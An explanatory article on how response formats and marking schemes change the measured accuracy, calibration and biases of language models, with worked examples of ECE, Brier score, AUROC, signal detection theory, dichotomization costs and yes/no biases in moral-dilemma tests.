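# How Response Format Changes Measured AI Capability, Honesty and Calibration

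## Response formats, marking schemes and calibration

Researchers find out what an AI language model knows, and how far to trust it, largely by asking it questions and marking the answers. They first have to decide which answers the model may give. It may have to choose between "yes" and "no", choose from those two and "unsure", give a number on a scale, or answer in its own words. This set of permitted answers is the response format, and the same model, with the same knowledge, can get quite different results under different formats.

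Take the statement "Lake Baikal holds more water than the five Great Lakes of North America combined", which is true, though not by much. Imagine a model that leans toward thinking it true, with about 60% confidence. A tester might end up with any of these records:

| Response format | The model's answer | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Yes" | A right answer |
| Yes, no or unsure | "Unsure" | No answer |
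| Confidence from 0 to 100 that the statement is true | "60" | A weak lean toward the truth |
| Free text | "Probably, though the two volumes are close." | A hedged sentence that someone has to interpret |

The lake and the model are the same in every row. In the first row, the model looks just as knowledgeable as one that is certain. In the second, it looks ignorant or careful, depending on how the reader interprets it. The number shows how confident the model is. The sentence also includes a reason, but someone has to decide whether "probably" counts as a yes.

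A forced binary format allows only two answers, with no way to decline. A three-way format adds "unsure" or "I don't know". A graded scale has ordered degrees, such as 0 to 5 or 0 to 100.

### The answer and the mark

A marking scheme is the rule for turning a model's answer into a score. A very common one gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A tester can change the marking scheme while keeping the response format fixed, or the reverse. People often confuse the two because "binary evaluation" can mean either yes/no answers or right/wrong marking.

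A binary response format can have graded marks. For example, a model that screens bank transfers may answer only "fraud" or "not fraud", while the tester might deduct ten points for a missed fraud and one point for a false alarm. The reverse also happens, as when an examiner reads a three-page free-text answer and marks it "pass". Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had models rate value statements from 0 to 10. For one of their comparisons, they then counted ratings above the midpoint as support and ratings below it as opposition, so that a 6 and a 10 became the same answer, and assigned exact midpoints at random.

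The difference between response format and marking scheme matters when fixing a test. Suppose a model guesses when it should decline. Adding an "unsure" option may not help if a right answer still scores 1 and anything else scores 0, because a guess at 60% confidence scores 0.6 points on average and "unsure" scores none. If a wrong answer loses two points, the same guess scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, so declining is better. Under that scheme, answering is better than declining only when confidence is above two thirds. This break-even point is the scheme's confidence threshold, usually written *t*.

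### Accuracy, honesty, calibration and abstention

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Honesty is saying what one believes, whether or not the belief is correct. A system that learned a wrong date from its training text and repeats it in good faith is honest but inaccurate. A system that agrees with a user despite having information to the contrary is dishonest, even if the user turns out to be right. "Belief" is an awkward word for a language model, and a test of honesty needs a stand-in for it, such as the answer the model gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it either way.

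Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Abstention is declining to give a substantive answer, and coverage is the share of questions a system answers.

A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. On a test of 100 statements, half of them true, a system that always answers "true, 50% confidence" is perfectly calibrated, even though its answers don't separate the true statements from the false ones. A system that gets 90 right and gives 100% confidence every time is far more useful, but it is overconfident by ten percentage points. A system that answers five correctly and abstains on the other 95 has an accuracy of 100% or 5%, depending on whether the tester divides by the number of questions answered or the number asked.

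Real models with similar accuracy can also differ in calibration, though less starkly. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models general-knowledge questions, school mathematics problems and questions built around common misconceptions, and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 81% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 78%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 15 for Gemini.

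### Measuring confidence

To check calibration, a tester needs a number for the model's confidence, which commonly comes from one of two sources. One is stated confidence, which researchers often call verbalized confidence. This is the probability of being right that the model gives when asked, as in "Yes, 60%".

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). If the software exposes these token probabilities, a tester can read off the values for "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.54 and "no" has 0.36, with the remainder spread over other words, a tester who counts only the two permitted answers gets 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60 for "yes". In a variant called P(True), the tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether that answer is correct, and takes the probability of the word "true". A model's stated confidence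 does not necessarily match its token probability.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%. It gets four of the first five right and two of the second five, so its accuracy is 0.6.

To find the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the tester sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

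ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. The example gives 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. Dai and Wang use ten bins of equal width and warn that the choice of bins matters a lot when a model uses only a few confidence values.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

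Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The outcome oᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and pᵢ is the confidence in that answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The ten answers add up to 2.25, which gives a mean of 2.25 / 10 = 0.225.

*AUROC*, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, concerns only the ranking of the answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

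AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them completely. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

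A second model gets the same six answers right but states 60% every time. Its ECE is a perfect zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, and its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's. A user who wants to discard doubtful answers from the first model can keep the five at 90%, four of which are right. The second model's answers can't be filtered this way because they all have the same stated confidence. A claim that one model is "better calibrated" than another may therefore be true but omit what a user most needs to know, which is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

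### What survey research had found about people

Survey researchers and psychometricians were debating response formats long before language models existed. They judge a format mainly by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is how consistent scores are, for example when the same people answer again two weeks later. Validity is whether the score measures what it should, which researchers often check by correlating it with a separate measure of the same thing.

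Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people, most of them undergraduates at the University of Leicester, rate a shop or restaurant that they knew. Each person rated the same five aspects of service on eleven scales, with 2 to 11 categories and then 101, and 129 of them repeated the exercise one to three weeks later. An overall rating of the place, from 0 to 100, served as the check on validity. Some of the results:

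| Number of categories | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability (correlation) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with overall rating | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| "Quick to use" (respondents' rating, 0–100) | 86.6 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 70.6 |
| "Allowed you to express your feelings adequately" (0–100) | 17.8 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 69.0 | 72.9 | 79.3 |

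Reliability rises from the shortest scales to about eight or nine categories and then falls slightly. The difference between two and seven categories is statistically significant, and so is the drop from nine to 101. The correlations with the overall rating follow a similar pattern, but none of the differences between them is significant. Preston and Colman conclude that scales with two to four categories are the least reliable and the least valid. Their other indices support this conclusion, but these correlations alone do not settle the question of validity. The clearest result, in the bottom row, is that people felt a two-point scale barely let them say what they thought.

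Later work mostly agrees about reliability. *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales* (Lozano and colleagues, 2008) simulated answers to 30 questions, with two to nine options and samples of 50 to 500. Reliability and validity both improved as options were added. The best range was four to seven, with little gain beyond that. Simulated respondents, however, do not get bored or misread a scale. *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (Simms and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 1,358 undergraduates to versions of a personality questionnaire with different numbers of options. Scales with two to five options measured less precisely, and nothing improved beyond six, but correlations with outside criteria did not follow that pattern.

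Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?*, tested another personality questionnaire on samples of 893 and 1,213 people. With two or three response options, more people scored at the very top or bottom of the range. Internal consistency, which reflects how closely answers to a scale's questions correlate, also appeared lower with fewer options, but the difference disappeared under a statistic designed for ranked categories. Some of the apparent unreliability of scales with few options may therefore come from the statistic used to measure it. Maydeu-Olivares, Kramp and colleagues observed in 2009 that a century of questionnaire research had produced no consensus on the best number of options.

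Some researchers defend binary questions. Dolnicar, Grün and Leisch (2011), in *Quick, simple and reliable*, had 148 Australian students judge six fast-food chains on eleven attributes, first with yes/no answers and a week later on a six-point scale. The binary version took an average of four minutes and the six-point version took six. About 70% of the students found the binary version easy, compared with 45% for the six-point version, and either would have given a market researcher much the same picture of the chains. In small follow-up groups that used the same format twice, people repeated 88.9% of their "yes" answers with either format. A weakness of the main study is that the binary version always came first. Dolnicar and Leisch (2012), in *One legacy of Mazanec*, gave separate groups of 100 people a binary or a seven-point version, and found the binary one more stable, more valid and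 faster to complete.

These results concern how consistently people answer. A format can also cause response bias, which pushes people toward an answer because of its wording, position or role instead of the content of the question. The best-known case in surveys is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes.

Rivera-Garrido, Ramos-Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous and binary sets of responses differ in the field*, compared yes/no and slider answers in a randomized experiment with 360 households in Santa Rosa de Copán, Honduras. Interviewers asked one adult in each household 30 questions about menstruation and reproductive rights. About half answered yes or no, and the rest moved a slider from 0 ("completely sure it will not happen") to 10 ("completely sure it will happen"). To compare the groups, the researchers counted slider answers above 5 as yes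 and those below 5 as no, and split the fives at random. People in the yes/no group gave about 2.3 more "yes" answers out of 30, a difference of 13%, and finished about two minutes sooner. The difference was significant on ten of the 30 questions, and on all ten the yes/no group said yes more often. The effect was largest for negatively worded questions, with about 37% more agreement.

Nobody knew the respondents' true opinions, so the experiment cannot show which format came closer to them. Its result also depends on splitting the slider at its midpoint, which the fast-food study gives some reason to question. When Dolnicar and colleagues worked out where each student switched from "yes" to "no", the midpoint of the six-point scale was the best dividing line for only 59% of them. For 31 of the 148, "applies a little bit" on the longer scale corresponded to "no" on the binary one. Those students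 also used the positive half of the longer scale more often than they said "yes" in the binary version, the opposite of the Honduran result. The extra agreement in Honduras is therefore good evidence that format can shift people's answers, but much weaker evidence that yes/no questions generally shift them toward "yes". The language models that Lu and colleagues tested gave fewer favourable judgments in the binary format than on the scale.

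## What information each format keeps

We can picture a model as having a degree of belief in each statement, from 0 to 1, and answering "yes" when that belief is above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a model that is 60% confident about Lake Baikal answers "yes", and so does a model that is 99% confident. The tester learns whether the belief is above the threshold, but doesn't see either value. If the threshold is 0.8, the model that is 60% confident answers "no", even though it thinks the statement is more likely true than false.

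This account comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. It separates sensitivity, which is how well an observer's evidence distinguishes the two kinds of case, from the criterion, which is where the threshold sits. A count of "yes" answers depends on both. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, point out that someone may report faint signals because their senses are keen or because they are ready to say "yes" to anything. To tell these apart, a tester also needs to know how often the person says "yes" when there is no signal.

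*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes pilot work in which four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written German chat messages. Under each of five prompts, every model labeled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI, which makes the models seem almost unable to detect AI text. But the models also rated their confidence, and the ratings from Claude Opus 4.6 tended to rank AI messages above human ones, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt. Its ratings kept much of the information that its labels lost, because the model rarely crossed the threshold for answering "AI". The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.34, so it tended to rank human messages above AI ones. A badly placed threshold can't cause this, because moving a threshold changes how many messages are labeled "AI" but not their order.

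An "unsure" option adds a second threshold. In the account that Lesmes and colleagues use, an observer says "yes" above a strict threshold, "no" below a lax one and "not sure" in between. If a model's thresholds were 0.75 and 0.25, a belief of 0.60 would produce "unsure". *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the general version, in which a scale with K categories has K − 1 thresholds, to models that grade text. A 0–100 scale therefore has 100 thresholds, which the tester also can't see.

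*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) shows that adding a middle grade can reveal changes in score that pass/fail verdicts hide. The verdicts in the study came from a language model that marks other models' work. Suppose that every underlying score moves away from the pass mark in proportion to its distance, so that a narrow pass becomes a clear one and a near miss becomes a bad one. No verdict changes, so pass/fail records can't reveal the shift, but some answers cross the boundary of a middle grade if there is one. Cole constructed 14 such stretches from the marking of mathematics and science answers, and all of them were invisible in the pass/fail record and visible with three grades. With 1,024 answers, a statistical test had at least a 96.5% chance of detecting a stretch by a factor of 1.5, though the test was unrealistically given the distribution of scores before and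 after. Cole's searches found no perfectly hidden change of this kind in ordinary training. Movements within a grade stay hidden however many grades there are.

### Information ceilings

A bit is the amount of information in a yes/no answer when both answers are equally likely. An answer chosen from K options carries at most log₂ K bits.

| Response format | Permitted answers | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
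| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or unsure | 3 | 1.58 |
| Scale from 0 to 20 | 21 | 4.39 |
| Scale from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.66 |

The average information per answer is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each answer. It is highest only when a model gives every permitted answer equally often. A model that says "yes" to 90 statements out of 100 conveys 0.47 bits per answer. The confidence figures that Dai and Wang collected on a 0–100 scale carried only 0.95 to 1.88 bits, because the models gave the same few values repeatedly.

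A high bit count isn't necessarily good, either. A program that picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 conveys the full 6.66 bits, but none of them relate to the question. To find out whether the extra gradations are useful, a tester has to compare the responses with the correct answers.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical models each judge 100 statements as true or false, and half the statements are true. Model A is 95% confident in 60 of its answers, of which 57 are right, and 55% confident in the other 40, of which 22 are right, for a total of 79. Model B is 95% confident in all 100 of its answers and also gets 79 right.

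| Response format | Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | Accuracy | 79% | 79% |
| "Unsure" below 75% confidence | Coverage | 60% | 100% |
| "Unsure" below 75% confidence | Accuracy when answering | 95% | 79% |
| Answer with confidence | Brier score | 0.1275 | 0.1915 |
| Answer with confidence | ECE | 0 | 0.16 |
| Answer with confidence | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.5 |

Model A would be more useful than model B, even though the forced binary format makes them look identical. Someone with time to check 40 answers by hand could check the 40 that model A gave with 55% confidence and find 18 of its 21 mistakes. Nothing in model B's output indicates which answers are more likely to be wrong, so checking 40 at random would find about eight mistakes.

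An "unsure" option shows the tester that model A can identify its doubtful answers. Whether 60 answers at 95% accuracy are better than 100 at 79% depends on how heavily the marking scheme penalizes wrong answers. The result also depends on the threshold. If model A chose "unsure" only when its confidence was below 50%, it would answer everything and look just like model B again. The tester also can't tell from the three-way record that model B is overconfident, because a perfectly calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 75% confident could also be right 79% of the time.

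The confidence figures do show it. Model B's confidence is 95% but its accuracy is 79%, and that gap accounts for its entire ECE of 0.16. Counting pairs as before gives model A an AUROC of about 0.79, which is close to its accuracy only by coincidence. Model B's AUROC is 0.5 because every pair ties.

### Splitting the Brier score

Model B's worse Brier score combines two separate faults. Meteorologists, who have the same problem with rain forecasts, pull them apart with a formula that Murphy published in 1973 and that Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives in a simpler way:

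Brier score = calibration term − resolution term + base-rate term

- Calibration term = Σ (n_k / N) × (conf_k − acc_k)²
- Resolution term = Σ (n_k / N) × (acc_k − acc)²
- Base-rate term = acc × (1 − acc)

Here k runs over the confidence values the model used, n_k is the number of answers at each value, acc_k is the share of those answers that were right, N is the total number of answers, and acc is overall accuracy. For model A, the resolution term is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.79)² + 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.79)² = 0.0384.

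| | Calibration | Resolution | Base rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.0384 | 0.1659 | 0.1275 |
| Model B | 0.0256 | 0 | 0.1659 | 0.1915 |

Siegert shows that each term is a Brier score or a difference between two Brier scores. The base-rate term is the score for saying "79%" every time, and Model B does worse than that. Replacing each of its 95s with 79 would improve its score by 0.0256, the calibration term, and no other single number would do better. Model A would still be ahead by 0.0384, because it separates its good answers from its doubtful ones, and replacing one number with another can't do that.

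In weather forecasting, the base rate is how often it rains, which is the same for every forecaster. Here it is the model's own accuracy, so models with different accuracies have different base-rate terms. The terms add up exactly only when the formula uses the confidence values the model gave. Grouping different values into bins can leave a remainder.

### One point or several on the ROC curve

Suppose models A and B each call 40 of the 50 true statements true and 11 of the 50 false statements true. Their hit rate is 0.80 and their false-alarm rate is 0.22. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. A binary record gives only one point on that curve, because all the answers came from one threshold. A stricter threshold could lower both rates and would raise neither, but the record doesn't show how much they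 would change.

Ratings supply more points. Suppose that model A's answers divide like this:

| Model A's answer | True statements | False statements | Hit rate, counting down to this row | False-alarm rate, counting down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, 95% | 29 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| True, 55% | 11 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| False, 55% | 9 | 11 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| False, 95% | 1 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

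Counting only the top row as "true" gives the results of a strict threshold, and adding the lower rows one at a time gives the results of laxer ones. *An efficient non-parametric analysis of recognition memory* uses this method to get n − 1 points from a single set of answers on an n-point scale. Including the last row always makes both rates 1, so model A's four categories give three useful points. Model B's answers give only one, because it never uses the two middle categories. The resulting curve shows how well a model separates true statements from false ones, whereas the AUROC of 0.79 measured how well model A's right answers could be separated from its wrong ones.

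With only one point, a tester has to assume the shape of the rest of the curve. As Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, argues, an index of accuracy implies a particular curve whether or not its users have one in mind. The usual measures of sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both models' binary answers give a d′ of 1.61. But model A's other two points give 1.95 and 2.20, so its apparent sensitivity depends on the threshold.

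The formula assumes that the evidence has the same spread for both kinds of case. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models over 168,000 trials and found unequal spreads in all three. This is a reason for caution about studies that use the formula to compute d′ from binary behaviour. One example is *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which counts refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

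Binary answers can also produce several points if the tester moves the threshold between runs. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* lists ways to do this with people, such as changing the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms, or telling them to be more cautious. The change must affect only the threshold, but when Cacioli varied temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, sensitivity changed as well. Ratings also have a weakness. A hearing study in *ASA 129th Meeting* (1995), a collection of conference abstracts, concluded that the boundaries between people's confidence categories vary considerably and that this changes the shape of the curve.

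### The cost of dichotomizing

Researchers sometimes collect graded answers and then dichotomize them, or split them into two categories, as Lu and colleagues did with their 0–10 ratings. If a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.05, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95, a split at 0.5 treats the first two as equal and the last two as equal, but it treats the middle two as opposites even though they are the closest pair. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) makes the same point with four people on a psychological scale.

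Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated the damage for two normally distributed variables. Splitting one of them multiplies their correlation by

h / √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of cases on one side of the cut and h is the height of the normal curve at the cut. At the median this gives 0.399 / 0.5, or about 0.80. One standard deviation from the middle, it gives 0.66.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's beliefs track experts' ratings of the same statements, and the true correlation is 0.30. By Cohen's figures, the tester needs 84 statements for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. If the beliefs are reduced to "high" or "low" by splitting them at the median, the tester needs 133 statements for the same chance, 58% more.

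Splitting both variables lowers the correlation more than splitting one. MacCallum and colleagues give the new correlation as (2/π) × arcsin(r), correcting Cohen's view that the factor of 0.80 applied twice. The two methods nearly agree for weak correlations, but for a correlation of 0.90, the correct result is 0.71 and Cohen's method gives 0.57.

In a small sample, a split can appear to help. When MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 50 cases with a true correlation of 0.30, the split raised the observed correlation by chance in 2,430 of them.

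Similar losses occur in AI testing. *CurveShift* (2026) tests the effect of converting an AI agent's success rate on each task into a pass if it is at least half. In a simulation, the true discrimination of the tasks (how sharply they separate strong agents from weak ones) was 1.0. The estimate was 0.49 from the converted data and 0.83 from the original rates. Multiple-choice tests lose information when the tester records only right or wrong. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) finds that also recording *which* wrong option a model chose roughly doubles the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the model's ability can be estimated from an answer. A tester can recover all of this information later if the original answers were kept, but not if the model was only allowed to answer "yes" or "no".

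### When binary answers lose little

Cohen's factor of 0.80 applies to a bell-shaped distribution, where many values lie close to the cut. A model's beliefs may be distributed differently. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the relationship is still a straight line, the factor is about 0.87. If every belief is either 0.05 or 0.95, nothing is lost, because the tester can infer the belief from the yes or no answer.

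*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models judge whether passages were relevant to search queries. Their token probabilities for binary verdicts averaged over 95% whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Discarding those probabilities loses little information because they hardly help to identify mistakes. When the same study asked for graded relevance instead, agreement with human annotators was lower than with binary labels. More categories leave more room for disagreement, but the result also suggests that a finer scale can record noise.

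Binary answers also work well for estimating an average over many questions, since a tester can make up for lost precision by asking more of them. People in the fast-food study by Dolnicar and colleagues answered quickly enough that they could have completed 50% more binary questions than graded ones in the same time, close to the 58% extra in Cohen's example. Binary answers save less with language models, because a number is only a token or two longer than a "yes". *CalibratedRubric* (2026) argues the opposite, that a graded question with L categories may carry up to L − 1 times as much information as a binary one and so require fewer judgments, but does not test this. More questions help only with averages, so Models A and B would both still score 79% on 100,000 similar statements.

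A binary format is easiest to justify when the decision is itself binary. A radiologist who reads a mammogram, for example, either recalls the woman for more tests or doesn't. *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study* (2008) compared binary answers with graded ratings, using nine radiologists and 155 examinations. A rating of suspicion doesn't by itself show whether the radiologist would order a recall, while a binary answer does. Similarly, the operator of a content filter that must block a message or let it through needs to know what the filter actually blocks. Graded scores are useful if the operator wants to move the threshold.

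### Repeated sampling

A tester who has only yes/no answers can ask the same question 20 times and count the "yes" answers. Twelve would suggest a degree of 60%. This works only if the answers vary. At temperature 0, which Dai and Wang used, a model always picks its most probable token. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60, the model answers "yes" all 20 times, and the repeats add no information.

At temperature 1, a model picks each token as often as its probability implies, so the share of "yes" answers slowly approaches the token probability as the question is repeated. For a probability of 0.60, the typical error is 11 percentage points after 20 repeats and five after 100. Probabilities near the extremes are even harder to recover this way. At 0.95, about 36% of testers who asked 20 times would get 20 identical answers. If the software exposes the token probability, a tester can read it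 once instead of sampling.

The share of "yes" answers may also differ from the underlying belief. Suppose a model's belief is 0.60 on average but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the model answers "yes" whenever the belief is above 0.50. It will answer "yes" 84% of the time. The share reflects how far the average belief is from the threshold, relative to the standard deviation.

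Another approach is to vary the question. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) scores the strength of the evidence in each question about whether a model should act, then plots how often the model says "yes" against that score. The steepness of the curve corresponds to sensitivity and its crossing point to the criterion. This can recover degrees even from a model that always answers the same question the same way, as long as the tester has a good measure of the evidence.

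## Forced yes-or-no answers and their biases

A forced yes-or-no answer hides differences of degree. It also adds errors, because the point at which a model switches from "no" to "yes" shifts with the wording of the question, the order of the options and the words or letters that stand for them. If that point were fixed, losing the degrees would do limited harm.

Lu and colleagues compared response formats on five models released in 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They gave each model the profile of a survey respondent, with details such as age, education and political views, and asked it to answer as that person would. In one task, the models judged 210 statements about values, on topics from abortion to the date of Thanksgiving. When the models rated the statements from 0 to 10 and the researchers split the ratings at the midpoint, 74.5% counted as support. When the models had to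 answer yes or no, support fell to 60.7%.

That drop alone might only mean that a model answers "yes" only above a 6, much as "applies a little bit" meant "no" to some of the students in the fast-food study. To test whether the wording mattered, Lu and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with digits. Support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and 58.7% when the meanings were swapped, both still well below 74.5%.

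The second task was to judge whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative:

| Format | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Scale from 1 to 6, split in the middle | 39.9% |
| K or L, with the meanings swapped in half the trials | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" Yes or no | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" Yes or no | 59.3% |

The questions in the last two rows require the same judgment, but the results differ by 36 percentage points. Some of this difference could be reasonable, since "no" fits both questions when a headline is neutral. But the prompt defined "no" as "positive" in one case and "negative" in the other, so a model that followed the instructions would have had no reason to classify the same headline differently.

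Lu and colleagues treat the letters K and L as free of bias, and conclude that binary formats push models toward negative judgments as well as toward the word "no". Another possible explanation is that models favor whichever option comes last. The K/L prompts always named the positive option first and the negative one second, as did the first yes/no question. The second yes/no question reversed the order. A preference for the last option would produce two low figures and a high one, which is the pattern in the table. It can't explain every result, because in the value task the version with 1 for support named support last and still produced less support than the scale did.

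Because the models were role-playing, each answer combines the model's reading of a statement with its guess about what a particular respondent would think, so the percentages don't measure the models' own views. Each profile stayed the same across formats, so the gap between formats is real, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it might differ with other prompts or tasks.

### "No" to a question and to its opposite

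Moral dilemmas are useful for testing this kind of inconsistency because a tester can ask about either of two opposite actions without knowing which is right. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested both models and people this way. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), which built on those dilemmas, reports that the models gave the same answer to a question and its opposite far more often than human sensitivity to framing would explain. The inconsistency persisted when the models answered the same questions repeatedly, so it wasn't just random variation.

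Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *OMIT the Action* that the same study found a stronger omission bias in models than in people. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, even when the scenario is changed so that doing nothing leads to the opposite outcome. One of Lee and colleagues' scenarios concerns a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend put the deer down. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second.

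Lee and colleagues wrote 218 such pairs and tested eight models, mostly small or older ones. On average, the models answered "no" to both questions in 30% of the pairs. The rate ranged from 55% for Gemma-3-12B to 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1's rate fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion. A model that rarely answers "no" to both questions can still contradict itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both in 23% of the pairs, so it contradicted itself in 29% overall.

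These figures don't establish omission bias, because "no" means inaction in every pair. A model biased toward inaction would give the same answers as one biased toward the word "no". Lee and colleagues swapped the outcomes, which rules out a preference for one outcome but doesn't separate the effect of the word from the effect of inaction.

### Crossing the question, the order and the labels

Huang separated these influences by varying each one independently. The study used 20 dilemmas on topics such as sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. Each is a choice between following a moral rule and causing harm or breaking the rule for the greater good. Huang tested ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. Each of the 1.35 million requests contained one question and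 no record of the others. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because two about vets triggered refusals in some models.

The basic unit is a pair of questions that differ in one word: "Do you APPROVE" of the greater-good course, and "Do you OPPOSE" it? Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours that course when "yes" is the answer in its favour, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Then:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

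b = p₊ − p₋

The first number, z, estimates the model's stance, from −1 for always against the course to 1 for always in favour. The second, b, measures the model's bias toward one answer word, and is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". A model that consistently favours the course has p₊ = p₋ = 1, so z = 1 and b = 0. A model that answers "no" to everything has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so z = 0 and b = −1.

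If the prompt always offers "yes or no" in that order, b could reflect a pull toward the second option instead of the word "no". Huang therefore asked every pair again with "no" printed first. Writing d_yf for the value of b when "yes" comes first and d_nf for its value when "no" comes first:

word effect = ½ × (d_yf + d_nf)

position effect = ½ × (d_yf − d_nf)

The two effects add up to d_yf, the figure an ordinary test with "yes" first would give. Averaging over both orders, or both questions, is called counterbalancing. It cancels an unwanted influence by making it act equally in opposite directions.

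This still doesn't separate the word "yes" from the act of affirming. To do that, Huang had the models answer with a letter, and varied what the letter meant. The table shows how three extreme models would respond:

| Question | Letter A means | A model that favours the course | A model that always picks A | A model that always affirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? | Yes | A | A | A |
| Approve? | No | B | A | B |
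| Oppose? | Yes | B | A | A |
| Oppose? | No | A | A | B |

The last three columns all differ, so a tester can estimate how closely a real model resembles each one. Huang also varied the printed order, making eight versions in all, which lets the tester separate out the effect of position as well. With only plain "yes" and "no" as answers, a tester could not distinguish a bias toward the word "yes" from a bias toward affirming.

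### Visible and hidden pulls

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest bias in an ordinary yes/no test when it answered without reasoning first. Its contrast was −0.91, meaning about 95% of its usable answers were "no", regardless of the question. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the order of the options for −0.21. When "no" came first, the contrast was still −0.48, or about 74% "no". When the options were letters, its bias toward affirming was +0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the model seems to have been drawn to the word "no" rather than to rejecting things. The exact size of the bias is uncertain because many replies didn't contain a clear yes or no, and only 43% of the planned sets of matched questions were complete. Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, with a contrast of −0.74.

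With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-Luna would pass the ordinary test, because neither its contrast (−0.08) nor its word effect (−0.03) was distinguishable from zero. But when it answered with letters, it had a pull of +0.42 toward affirming, or about 71% affirmative answers to questions that were half "approve" and half "oppose". The pull also appeared when Huang replaced the letters with numerals, plus and minus signs, Chinese words, and "I do" and "I do not".

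Huang interprets this as a hidden bias that balanced yes/no tests cannot expose. That is plausible but requires a coincidence. Luna did not answer "yes" too often in the ordinary format, so a bias of about the same size toward the word "no" must have cancelled any bias toward affirming. The lettered format might instead have created or strengthened the bias toward affirming.

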